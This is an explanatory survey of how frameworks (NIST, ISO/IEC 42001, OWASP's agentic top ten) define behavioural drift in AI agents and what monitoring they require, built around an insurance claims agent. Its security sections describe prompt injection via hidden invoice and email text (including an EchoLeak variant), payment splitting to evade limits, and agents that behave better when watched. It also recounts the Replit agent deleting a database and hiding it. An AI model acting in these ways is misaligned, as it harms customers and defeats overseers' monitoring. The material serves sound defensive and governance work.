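# Behavioural drift in autonomous AI agents: how frameworks define it and what monitoring they require

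## What an agent's behaviour consists of and what can change it

Behavioural drift is an unapproved change over time in what an AI agent does. An agent is a large language model with instructions, tools and memory that let it carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, approve purchases and change records. They usually test an agent before deploying it, but drift can make the results out of date. An agent that passed in January may act differently in June, or differently at the end of a long task than at its start, though nobody decided that it should. Security agencies, standards bodies and researchers use the word "drift" to mean different things.

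### The parts of an agent

An insurance company might use an agent to handle claims. The agent either approves a claim, which triggers payment, or refers it to a person. A language model, which the insurer rents from an outside provider, reads the claim and picks the next step. The insurer's staff have written instructions on what to approve, what to refer and what to check first. Tools are programs that the model can call, for instance to look up a policy, open an invoice or order a payment. Permissions limit what those tools may do, so that the agent can, for example, pay a claim but not alter a policy. Memory holds notes from earlier claims, which the software gives to the model when a similar claim comes in. A run is all the steps taken to handle one claim.

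The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the agency wrote with five partner agencies in 2026, lists much the same parts. One of its scenarios resembles that of the claims agent. An organisation lets an agent approve procurement, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the day of deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access and approves payments, although the model has not changed since deployment.

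Testing the model alone is therefore not enough to predict how the agent will act. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) makes this point about banks, whose rules for managing model risk assume that a model keeps the same weights (the numbers set by training), inputs and outputs until somebody formally changes it. But what an agent computes also depends on the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls, the software that links its steps, and chance.

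### Behaviour as a probability

Because of that element of chance, the same claim can end in approval on one run and in referral on the next. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give this as one reason why testing before release is not enough. A single decision therefore tells an insurer little about the agent's behaviour. Behaviour is better defined as how often the agent takes each action, given the task and the context:

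P(action | task, context)

The task is the claim. The context is whatever else bears on the run at that moment, such as the notes that memory has supplied, the documents already opened and the steps already taken. Which claims come in is a separate matter, with its own distribution, P(task). The figure that a claims manager sees each month, the overall share of approvals, mixes everything together:

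P(action) = Σ P(task) × P(context | task) × P(action | task, context)

where the sum runs over all tasks and contexts. If approvals fall, the agent may be treating the same claims differently, or it may be receiving different claims, and the monthly figure is compatible with both.

Memory is hard to place in this scheme because it is part of the agent but acts by changing the context. An agent with a frozen model and a growing store of notes can keep exactly the same P(action | task, context) and still treat the same claim differently later, because the notes have changed. Whether that is a change in behaviour depends on whether one holds the notes fixed when comparing. An engineer might do so and find no change, but a customer whose claim has gone to the back of a queue would say the agent's behaviour had changed.

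### What can change an agent's conduct

The insurer has least control over a new model version. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how providers change a model's weights, safety policies or serving systems while the address to which customers send requests stays the same. It cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Either a change in formatting or a loss of skill can cause such a fall, but the damage is much the same for software that passes the answer straight to another program.

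A better model can still do worse on particular claims. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers six updates and six benchmarks, and reports that average accuracy can rise while the new version fails individual questions that the old one got right. No single signal available when the model answers predicted these failures. The insurer cannot keep the old version indefinitely, because providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). The same work treats written instructions as a specification that a newer model may interpret differently. After an update, an agent told to "refer unusual claims" could send many more claims to a person, even though the instruction has not changed.

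Somebody may also edit the instructions or the tools. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes how small variations in wording can produce inconsistent formats that break the next program in the chain. A sentence meant to make the claims agent more polite might therefore stop its payment orders from going through. Even a tool's description can affect behaviour, because the model reads it when choosing which tool to call. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a supplier who rewrites the description of a repair-cost estimator could change which estimates the claims agent relies on.

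Accumulated memory can change an agent's behaviour without anyone making an edit. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that put models through the same scenarios with no stored memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones, five times each, and counted how many parameters of the agent's tool calls flipped. Biased memories flipped many parameters in every model, while neutral memories flipped few. In the claims agent, a parameter might be the sum in a payment order, and a biased memory might be a note that customers of one branch always exaggerate. Notes can also change while stored. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a stored preference can become stronger or weaker as software repeatedly summarises it, losing some information each time.

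Restoring an agent's original instructions may not restore its original behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a pilot in which an agent worked under an edited description of itself and accumulated 50 memory items before the experimenters restored the original description. Afterwards, its responses still differed from its initial ones nearly as much as they had before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the change, but almost any disturbance of the context can alter a model's wording considerably. The pilot had no condition that restored the description and also cleared the memory, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

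A long context can change an agent's behaviour even when its memory starts out empty. One claim, for example, may involve dozens of letters, estimates and phone notes. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes that old material crowds out what matters, and that the agent's outputs return to it as inputs, so that a slight early bias is repeated and grows. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper's figures come from simulated workflows and do not measure how often either happens in practice. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text. Past that limit, the software may replace the earlier part of the run with a summary, a step known as context compaction, and the summary may omit a condition from the customer's first letter.

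A change in tasks can change the results even when the agent stays the same. After a storm, the insurer receives many more claims for roof damage, which the agent is instructed to refer. The overall share of approvals falls, although the agent treats each kind of claim as it did before.

An attacker can change an agent's behaviour through what the agent reads. For example, someone hides a line in an invoice telling the agent to treat the claim as already checked, and the model takes it for an instruction. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) counts this as drift, along with cases where the agent interprets a vague sub-goal too broadly with no attacker involved. It also notes that when an agent can use tools to make payments, clearing its message history does not recover money it has already paid out.

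The remaining cause is chance variation between identical runs, which can look like any of the others. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 prompts to several versions of the model Claude, three to five times each. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next. They suggest that the provider made an unannounced change. But they also report that some responses to identical prompts passed all checks on one run and failed on another, so the next-day failure could easily be chance variation too. They acknowledge that a customer who sees a change often cannot tell whether it came from the weights, the safety policies, the serving system or randomness. If behaviour is a probability, two runs can have different outcomes even when the probability is the same, and showing that it has changed requires repeated runs of the same tasks.

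### Within one run and across weeks of runs

These causes work on two timescales. Within a single run, the context fills up, a hidden instruction takes effect or a sub-goal grows beyond what the insurer asked for, so it makes sense to compare the agent's late steps with its original task. Across weeks of runs, providers release models, staff edit instructions, notes accumulate and the claims change with the season. Here it makes sense to compare this month's runs with those on which the insurer based its approval. An agent may do well on one timescale and badly on the other. For example, it might stay on task throughout every claim but refer far more claims than it did in spring.

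Memory links drift within a run to drift across runs, because a note written during one bad run comes back in later ones. Published figures do not always separate the two. Rath measures drift by number of interactions, using simulated workflows of 5 to 1,847 interactions to represent periods of 3 to 18 months. The number of interactions alone does not show whether an agent drifted during one long job or over many short ones.

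The pace of a change can hint at its cause. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of how engineers monitor changing data, distinguishes four patterns. Abrupt change happens at once, as when a provider switches every customer to a new model overnight. In incremental change the distribution moves smoothly, as it might if an agent's memory grew slowly. Gradual change here means that old and new alternate for a while, as they would if the provider sent only some requests to the new version. Recurring change comes back, as storm claims do every winter. The survey is about data streams, so the agent examples are only analogies. An insurer that looked only at monthly averages would find it hard to tell these patterns apart.

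### How "drift" passed from predictive models to agents

The word comes from the monitoring of predictive models, such as a program that scores a claim for the likelihood of fraud. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, write X for the input and y for the correct answer, and say that concept drift occurs when their joint probability changes from one moment to the next:

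P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y)

Since P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X), the change can come from either factor or both. When only P(X) changes, the model receives a different mix of claims, which Lu and colleagues call virtual drift. They call it actual drift when P(y | X) changes, meaning that the right answer for the same claim is now different.

The terms for drift are used inconsistently. Hinder and colleagues note that some authors call a change in P(X) "data drift" and keep "concept drift" for a change in P(y | X), so "concept drift" can mean either the whole subject or one part of it. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) gives another name, dataset shift, for a joint distribution that differs between training and testing. The narrower senses are more useful for agents. In these senses, distribution shift is a change in the tasks or inputs that reach the agent, whether or not its way of handling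 them changes, and concept drift is a change in which answer is correct for a given input.

P(task) × P(action | task, context) looks like the older formula P(X) × P(y | X), but the resemblance is misleading because y is the correct answer, whereas the action is what the agent actually does. Suppose a court rules that a standard policy covers damage from blocked drains. The agent should now approve claims that it rightly referred last week, but it keeps referring them. This is concept drift: the correct action has changed, and the agent is wrong because its behaviour has not.

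Between updates, a traditional fraud score was a fixed calculation applied to a changing world, so there was little need for a term for changes in its own behaviour. Agent monitoring took both its practices and its vocabulary from earlier systems. Rao and colleagues trace a line from DevOps, the automated testing and monitoring of ordinary software, to MLOps for machine learning, and then to the "LLMOps" and "AgentOps" that firms now propose. Rath says he adapts monitoring methods from predictive models.

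Narayanan and Nagaraj give four reasons why those methods do not carry over unchanged. An agent's path to a decision varies from run to run because chance enters at every step of its reasoning. It chooses its tools while it works. It may hand part of the task to other agents that nobody has checked, and its provider may change the underlying model on the provider's own schedule. Narayanan and Nagaraj imagine a credit agent that steadily approves 73% of applications while its reasons for approving them shift in a way that an applicant could exploit. A test on the share of approvals would miss this shift. The case is hypothetical and their results are simulated, but a stable total can indeed hide changes that cancel out.

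### Three questions for any definition

When the agent itself can change, defining "drift" as a difference between two sets of data is not enough. A fuller definition must cover three questions.

Detecting a change in an agent's behaviour requires a standard to compare it with. An insurer could use the agent's written instructions, its test results at approval, or last month's runs. Rath uses an agent's first 20 interactions, so any fault present from the start counts as normal behaviour. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose using a set of test runs that people have partly reviewed. In practice there may be no standard, since participants at NIST's workshops were still asking how to establish baselines and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

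Two papers conflict on which causes of change count as "behavioral drift". Chishti and colleagues use the term for unintended changes that follow a provider's silent updates. Rath uses it for decisions that depart from the agent's design without explicit changes to the model's parameters, which excludes a silent change of weights. An insurer that asks its supplier for "drift monitoring" could therefore get either of two quite different products.

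The statistical tradition gives little help in settling who decides whether a change is acceptable. Hinder and colleagues want monitoring to establish whether and when the data changed, how much, where, and in what way, all of which one can in principle work out from the data. Whether a change was approved depends instead on what people decided. Suppose the claims agent starts referring every invoice from one garage. If the claims manager ordered that, recorded it and had it tested before release, it is a planned update. If it came from a few notes in the agent's memory, nobody approved it, though the manager may still welcome it if the garage turns out to be padding its bills.

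## Drift as a change in data or performance

For engineers who monitored fraud scores, drift meant that incoming claims no longer resembled earlier ones or that the score was right less often. They could measure both, and they had little reason to ask who had approved a change. This is still the simplest account of drift, and much of what NIST has published on monitoring fits it.

### The case for measuring inputs and results

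Suppose the insurer draws 200 claims at random each month, has experienced staff decide them without seeing what the agent did, and counts how often the two decisions match. It also counts how many claims concern roofs, drains or burglaries. Any analyst with the same records will get the same figures, without access to the rented model's internals. The cause of a change hardly matters at this stage, because a silent update, a misleading note in memory and a reworded tool description all lower the match rate if they lead to wrong decisions, which cost the insurer money.

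Reviewers can measure a change in data or performance without working out what the agent was trying to do. Judging that an agent is deceptive or has adopted a different goal requires interpreting its steps, and careful reviewers can disagree about the same run. They are much less likely to disagree about whether the match rate fell from 94% to 88%.

Changes in the inputs are worth monitoring even when no errors have been found. Approval tests show how the agent handles the kinds of claims they include. If one test claim in fifty involved flooding and a third of this month's claims do, the test results are weak evidence of how well the agent is handling this month's claims. Input changes can also be detected sooner than errors, because the insurer can count flood claims on the day they arrive, while a dispute over the right decision may last for months.

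There is also a practical argument for monitoring performance and input data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry writing, found that performance and drift receive far more attention than the concerns it groups under "responsible" machine learning, and that the tools for monitoring them are more mature, though few are automated and easy to customise. An insurer starting to monitor its agent this year will therefore find more help with accuracy and input data than with most other things it might want to track.

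### Where NIST's 2026 report puts drift

In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues report what practitioners said they monitor after deployment and what makes monitoring difficult. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 participants from a NIST consortium. These counts add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. The team also read papers, starting with 23 and following citations and suggestions until it had 87, none later than June 2025.

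Staff drafted categories of monitoring by comparing their own grouping of the first papers with groupings that three language models produced from the abstracts. Workshop participants criticised the draft, and two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. This process produced six categories, each with a guiding question. The last column of the table below applies them to the claims agent.

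| Category | Guiding question | What the insurer might look at |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of correct decisions |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Waiting times and failed tool calls |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand why a claim went to a person |
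| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Hidden instructions in invoices |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether payment records meet legal requirements |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Effects on households that depend on prompt payment |

Drift comes under functionality. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who regard changes in the data alone, before and after release, as one of the first things monitoring has to detect. A workshop participant asked how to tell when a model becomes "stale". Both remarks suit a fixed model in a changing world, like the old fraud score. Another participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when the loop between monitoring and intervention gets tighter. That question is relevant to agents because their instructions are easy to edit.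 If the insurer rewords them every time accuracy dips, its monthly figures will reflect those edits as well as any drift.

The report places deceptive behaviour under security. It cites Yampolskiy, who warns that an AI system could behave differently when aware of being monitored, and Balesni and colleagues, who describe models that appear cooperative under observation but pursue other aims when detection is unlikely. One participant wanted to know whether a model might be actively trying to subvert its own monitoring. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, lists methods for detecting deceptive behaviour among the underexplored topics.

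The division makes sense for an organisation whose data analysts and security staff work in different departments, but the categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. If the claims agent handled claims more carefully whenever it recognised a check, the analysts would be measuring its best behaviour and would report in good faith that it was working as intended. The word "drift" also appears in a second category, human factors, where a participant used "interpretive drift" to mean that people change their own behaviour as they use a system.

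### Baselines, thresholds and correct answers

The report distinguishes gaps, which are underexplored topics, from barriers, which are known obstacles to good monitoring. The report lists two gaps under functionality. Participants lacked a systematic way to compare models, and they lacked agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction.

Choosing a threshold is difficult. Suppose staff agreed with the claims agent on 94% of the test claims. If the insurer investigates whenever the monthly figure falls below 93%, it will often investigate when nothing is wrong, because with 200 claims a month chance alone can easily shift the figure by three points. If it waits for 85%, the agent may be getting one claim in seven wrong before anybody looks. The better choice depends on what a wrong payment costs the business compared with an unnecessary investigation,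 which the insurer can't determine from the claims data.

The first of the three barriers is detecting drift and falling performance. The second is a shortage of reliable correct answers, or ground truth. Dolin and colleagues, as quoted in the report, describe such answers as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. The insurer's monthly sample takes staff time, and the insurer bought the agent partly to save staff time. Nobody has written down a right answer for many of the steps an agent takes, either. Experienced staff can say whether the insurer should have paid a claim, but they may not agree on whether the agent needed to open the second invoice before paying it.

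The third barrier is the effort of tracking performance over long periods, which takes extra logging and a long wait for results. The report cites Chan and colleagues, who think long-term tracking of agents may be necessary to find impacts that are delayed and spread thinly. For example, a customer whom the agent underpaid in January may complain in November, when the provider may already have replaced the model. Participants also mentioned the cost of monitoring long agent tasks.

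Rao and colleagues document these difficulties and the views of the people who reported them. They impose no duties and recommend no particular baseline or threshold. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it has no figures on how often deployed agents drift, and the literature it covers predates most of the recent research on agents. Nobody recorded the workshop sessions, so the quotations are near-verbatim notes.

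Rao and colleagues note that people who discussed functionality seemed less concerned with what to monitor than with how to monitor it. That is understandable for a fraud score, which can eventually be checked against whether fraud occurred. The observation may not carry over to agents, because an agent leaves a much longer record and someone has to decide which parts of it count as functioning.

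### The wording of the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI, and it covers far more than monitoring. As an example of how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software, NIST cites training data that can change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and so affect how a system functions. Appendix B gives the full comparison. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists dependence on training data first in its summary of these differences. It also mentions that pre-trained models can improve performance but may add statistical uncertainty.

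The framework's main part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions, govern, map, measure and manage, and lists numbered outcomes under each. The outcome closest to drift is MEASURE 2.4, under which organisations monitor "the functionality and behavior of the AI system and its components" once the system is in production. Under MANAGE 4.1, they carry out monitoring plans after deployment, including ways to collect input from users, appeal or override decisions, respond to incidents and manage changes. Under MANAGE 2.4, they make someone responsible for replacing, disengaging or switching off a system whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". NIST adds that the actions in the framework "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may pick the parts they need.

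In the companion guidance, NIST's *Measure* says under MEASURE 2.4 that AI systems may face new issues and risks in production as their environment evolves. It calls this effect "drift" and says that it results in systems that "no longer meet the assumptions and limitations of the original design". The suggested actions are close to what the insurer's analysts were doing above. They include comparing production metrics with those from pre-deployment testing, looking for differences in the distribution of inputs or outputs, setting alerts for anomalies, and checking outputs against correct answers as these become available. For unexpected data, NIST also suggests review by trained people with clearly defined responsibilities.

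NIST's definition of drift is narrower than its MEASURE 2.4 outcome. NIST describes drift as starting in the environment, which fits a run of storm claims or a court ruling that changes the correct answer. Misleading notes that build up in the agent's own memory fit much less well, because they are part of the system. But MEASURE 2.4 covers behaviour and components as well as functionality, so an insurer following it would have to monitor the agent's memory and tools whether or not it called their changes drift.

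NIST leaves the size of an acceptable change to each organisation. Its guidance suggests that organisations document their answer to the question "How much distributional shift or model drift from baseline performance is acceptable?" but gives no figure, in line with the framework's general policy of not prescribing risk tolerance. The framework also warns that a baseline is hard to find for systems that replace human work, because they perform tasks differently from people. If the insurer uses its former claims staff as the baseline for the claims agent, the two may reach the same decisions in quite different ways.

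### ISO standards and the revisions of 2026

NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology. The definition covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This includes the claims agent, so the framework applies to agents even though NIST published it before most companies had any.

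ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for management systems, the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. The full text is for sale, and only summaries of its requirements are public. Control A.6.2.6 covers operation and monitoring. According to Aviso Consultancy's *AI system operation and monitoring*, the organisation must define and document what an AI system needs for continued operation, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. This leaves the organisation to decide what "performance" means for its own system.

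AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* lists control A.6.2.6 among its resources. It describes rules that set thresholds for acceptable deviations, and says that a deviation beyond them may indicate data drift, worse model performance or bias. An insurer that buys monitoring to satisfy A.6.2.6 could easily end up with a product built on the older idea of drift, without having considered another.

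An organisation also risks monitoring its management processes instead of its agent's behaviour. *Information technology*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 42001, describes the standard's performance evaluation as procedures for monitoring, measurement, internal audit and management review that focus on the AI management system. NIST's table matching its framework with the final draft of the standard pairs the ongoing review of an organisation's risk management process with clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. Both kinds of review are worthwhile, but an auditor could find that an insurer had minuted every meeting and assigned every role even though its agent had started treating claims differently.

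Some of these texts are changing. The catalogue lists a 2026 European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, which carries over the 2023 edition. NIST is revising its framework and will update the companion guidance afterwards. According to NIST's web page for the current version, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House told the institute in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but none of those edits concerns monitoring.

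NIST also has newer projects under way. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations. The comment period ran until October 6, 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reports on an April 2026 concept note for a version of the risk framework for energy, water and transport operators. The note is an early outline and is not binding. NIST is also preparing sets of security controls tailored to AI systems. An insurer that needs a definition of drift for its agent this year will not find a finished one in the evaluation draft or the concept note.

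### An agent whose accuracy stays the same

The claims agent can change without affecting either of the analysts' measures. On the day of deployment, the insurer gave it a tool for searching the company's email archive, in case it proved useful. During the approval tests and for months afterwards, the agent never used the tool. It looked up the policy, opened the invoice, and approved or referred the claim. By June, it also searches the archive in three out of ten runs and reads whatever comes up, including letters between customers and their lawyers. Staff still agree with 94% of its decisions, and the claims are of the same kinds as before.

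Call the whole sequence of steps in a run its path. The probability of a decision is then a sum over all the paths that end in that decision:

P(decision | task) = Σ P(path | task)

Analysts measure accuracy using only the left-hand side, which can stay as steady as the imagined credit agent's approval rate even when the paths to approval change. In January nearly every approval came by the short path, but in June many came through the email archive. The input measures do not capture this change either, because they describe only the claims.

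Someone who holds the older view can reasonably reply that the analysts measured too little, since functionality need not mean only final decisions. The insurer can log every tool call, measure the share of runs that use each tool, the number of steps per run, or the sums in payment orders, and compare the results with those from the approval tests, as it does with accuracy. The first search of the email archive would stand out against a baseline of zero, although a tool that an agent never used in 300 test runs could still have had a true rate of use of about 1%. NIST's wording allows this kind of monitoring. MEASURE 2.4 explicitly mentions behaviour and components, and the companion guidance recommends watching the distribution of outputs, which for an agent can reasonably include its tool calls. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* likewise lists model behaviour among the main things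 that people monitor, alongside data and operations.

The answer meets the objection that the view covers only accuracy, but it also makes the view more demanding than it first appeared. An agent's record contains a great many things to count, and the insurer has to choose among them in advance. Workshop participants in Rao and colleagues' report raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where the data are easiest to get. Tool calls are easy to count because software already logs them, but it takes more work to find out what the agent looked for in the archive, or whether a sentence in an old email influenced a payment.

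Even with better logging, counts may also fail to show whether a change in behaviour is good or bad. If the analysts notice the email searches, they can report when the searches began, how common they are and which kinds of claims prompt them. The searches may be an improvement, if old correspondence helps the agent recognise an invoice that the insurer has already paid, or they may be a serious breach of confidentiality. The counts and the 94% could be the same in either case.

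The older view of drift was attractive because it avoided judging the agent's intentions, but it still requires judging the insurer's. NIST's question for functionality is whether the system continues to work "as intended", and MANAGE 2.4 refers to "intended use". The insurer's intention is usually clear for final decisions, because it wants the agent to pay valid claims and refer doubtful ones. But it may never have decided how the agent should carry out the steps in between. Whoever gave the agent the email tool at deployment did not write down whether or when it should search the archive, and the analysts cannot work that out from a log of tool calls.

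## Drift as departure from authorised behaviour

On this view, an agent has drifted when it acts outside the function its owner authorised, and a security team can establish the reason later. To judge the claims agent's searches of the email archive, the team would first ask whether the insurer had authorised the agent to read letters between customers and their lawyers. If it had not, the first search was already a breach, however often staff agree with the agent's decisions.

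### Acting before the cause is clear

If an agent sends a customer's legal correspondence to a garage, the customer is equally exposed whether an attacker hid an instruction in an invoice, an engineer gave the agent too much access, or notes in the agent's memory slowly changed what it looks for. Finding the cause may take weeks, and the agent can pay many claims in that time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that long chains of delegated tasks make it hard to trace what caused an action. An insurer that waited for a diagnosis before intervening would leave the agent running without knowing why it was misbehaving.

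A compromised agent can also look normal at every step. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a security company's lesson for software developers, describes agents whose actions seem reasonable individually but become harmful as a pattern, so rules that check each action in isolation do not contain them. Suppose the claims agent may pay up to £1,000 without a person's approval, and it settles a claim for £4,500 with five payments of £900. Each payment is within the limit, but together they exceed it without anyone's approval. Accuracy figures would not reveal this either, because the claim may be valid and experienced staff would have paid it too. Somebody has to compare the whole run with what the insurer meant the agent to do.

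Logs may not help much if the monitoring checks only who acted. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker works through a trusted agent, so the audit records look legitimate and the organisation discovers the fraud late.

An agent can depart from authorised behaviour while staying within its software permissions, which makes such departures harder to detect. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation has given an agent that installs security patches broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both, although nobody with the authority to do so had decided that a patching agent should delete logs.

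The authorised function is therefore narrower than the agent's permissions, and somebody has to write it down. Every search of the email archive would pass a permissions check, since the insurer gave the agent that tool. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Intent Profile", a structured record of the constraints on the agent from its organisation, role and developer. The agencies recommend the simpler approach of setting clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. If the insurer had written that the agent may search the archive only to find earlier payments of the same invoice, a reviewer could check each search against that rule. Without it, the security team could judge the searches no better than the analysts could.

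### Rogue agents in the OWASP list

OWASP, a community of software security practitioners that publishes ranked lists of security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on December 9, 2025 (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 experts worked on the list, which is voluntary and which OWASP describes as practical guidance. Its last entry, ASI10 ("Rogue Agents"), comes closest to treating drift as a security problem.

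Snyk describes rogue agents as malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully, deceptively or parasitically among other agents or people. SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* uses almost the same words. Both descriptions depend on what the agent was meant to do, so a fall in accuracy alone would not make the claims agent rogue.

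According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a hidden instruction or a tampered component may start the divergence, but the ASI10 entry covers the loss of "behavioral integrity" once divergence has begun. Suppose the claims agent receives a garage's invoice with a hidden line on Monday and approves it unchecked. If the agent keeps approving that garage's invoices unchecked for the rest of the week, ASI10 covers the later approvals, which deleting Monday's invoice would not stop. The distinction is useful because a company may have good filters for incoming documents but no way to notice when a malicious one gets through.

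These accounts differ on whether drift causes an agent to depart from authorised behaviour or is the departure itself. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the leaders of the OWASP list, names behavioural drift as one of the things that can make an agent rogue, along with repeated injections and compromised components. PointGuard AI writes of an intrusion that initiates the drift, which treats drift as the departure. An insurer reading both could reasonably wonder whether to monitor drift as an early warning or as the damage itself.

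Sources also disagree about whether an attacker can be involved. Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI* says that ASI10 covers misalignment that develops without any attacker. Snyk's description includes compromised agents, which suggests that an attacker may well be involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, explicitly includes agents that an adversary operates. Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, a developer's account of applying the entry to his own software, quotes a definition that lists misconfiguration, prompt injection, model issues and compromised components as possible causes.

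The broader reading, in which ASI10 includes attacks, fits the security view better. If ASI10 excluded attacks, the insurer would have to rule out an attacker before applying the entry, but the security view is useful mainly because it lets the insurer act before doing so. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a supplier that follows Indusface's narrower reading might sell "rogue agent monitoring" that leaves compromised agents to another product.

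Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* gives three examples of rogue behaviour: an agent that keeps leaking data after a single prompt injection, an approval agent that silently approves unsafe actions, and a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups. The cost-cutting agent could do this without an attacker's involvement, because deleting backups does save money.

Sotiropoulos cites an incident at Replit, a company that offers an AI agent for writing software. The agent made up a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted the production database. It then gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion, and Replit's chief executive said the agent "hid it and lied about it". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the article by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that announced the list, cites the same case as an example of concealment and self-directed action.

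The Replit incident is good evidence that an agent can act outside its authorised function with serious results, but it is weak evidence of drift, because an agent can be rogue without having changed. Sotiropoulos offers no record of the agent behaving differently earlier, and it may have been just as likely to delete a database on its first day.

An agent can also change without becoming rogue. If the claims agent refers twice as many claims in June as in January, it is still acting within its authority, because the insurer allows it to refer any claim it finds doubtful. Customers wait longer and staff have more work, but a monitor that checks only for departures from the authorised function would not raise an alert. The insurer would need the analysts' monthly figures to notice the change.

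### What the entry's controls look like in practice

Velida counts seven guidelines for prevention and mitigation in the entry. One that he quotes is to keep signed, unalterable logs of every action, tool call and message between agents. Another is to set up "trust zones" with strict rules on communication between them, and restricted environments in which an agent has only the access it needs. For detection, the entry suggests watchdog agents that check other agents' behaviour and look for signs of collusion or an abnormal number of actions. For containment, it suggests using kill switches, withdrawing credentials, and quarantining a suspicious agent so that investigators can examine it.

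Velida's agent, Biotrackr, answers questions about his health data using 12 read-only tools. If it went rogue, it could give him bad advice about his sleep or run up a large bill, but it could not delete his records through those tools. The claims agent cannot be limited to reading, because part of its job is to order payments, but the insurer could still remove its access to the email archive.

His detection rule counts the tool calls an agent makes to answer a question. He expects one to three, proposes an alert above five, and considers the agent "almost certainly rogue" above ten. These figures are one developer's expectations for one small application, and he only recommends the rule, since Biotrackr has no automatic alerts of this kind yet. A count would also miss an agent that makes the usual number of calls for the wrong purpose.

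The kill switch is more convincing. Biotrackr's agent has its own digital identity, separate from the application's. Disabling that identity cuts the agent off from its data within seconds while the rest of the application keeps running, and Velida can re-enable it later. But a person still has to notice the problem and type the command. If the insurer took three weeks to notice the odd payments, a switch that works in seconds would prevent very little of the loss.

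On September 2, 2026, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents and a new edition of its list for applications built on language models. Calling it a standard does not give it legal force, and a place in the top ten does not oblige a company to install a kill switch.

### Goal hijack and the search for an attacker

Entry ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers attacks such as an instruction hidden in an invoice. According to Sotiropoulos, the instruction can also arrive in an email or another agent's output. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* links the weakness to the natural language that makes agents easy to use.

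Sotiropoulos illustrates the entry with a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends somebody in an organisation an email containing a hidden instruction. Later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the email thread. The assistant reads the instruction and, instead of summarising, collects earlier emails and attachments and sends them outside the organisation. The employee has not clicked on anything suspicious, and the assistant has used only the access the employee already had.

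*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns ASI01 into a rule that an auditor can apply to a recorded run. It stores the run as a graph in which goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions are linked points. The auditor begins at the agent's goal and checks three conditions:

- The goal has changed in meaning, or the task has grown, compared with the original prompt.
- Following the links backwards leads to an untrusted outside input, a poisoned memory or a message from another agent whose identity nobody has verified.
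- Following the links forwards shows that the altered goal drove the agent's later decisions and actions.

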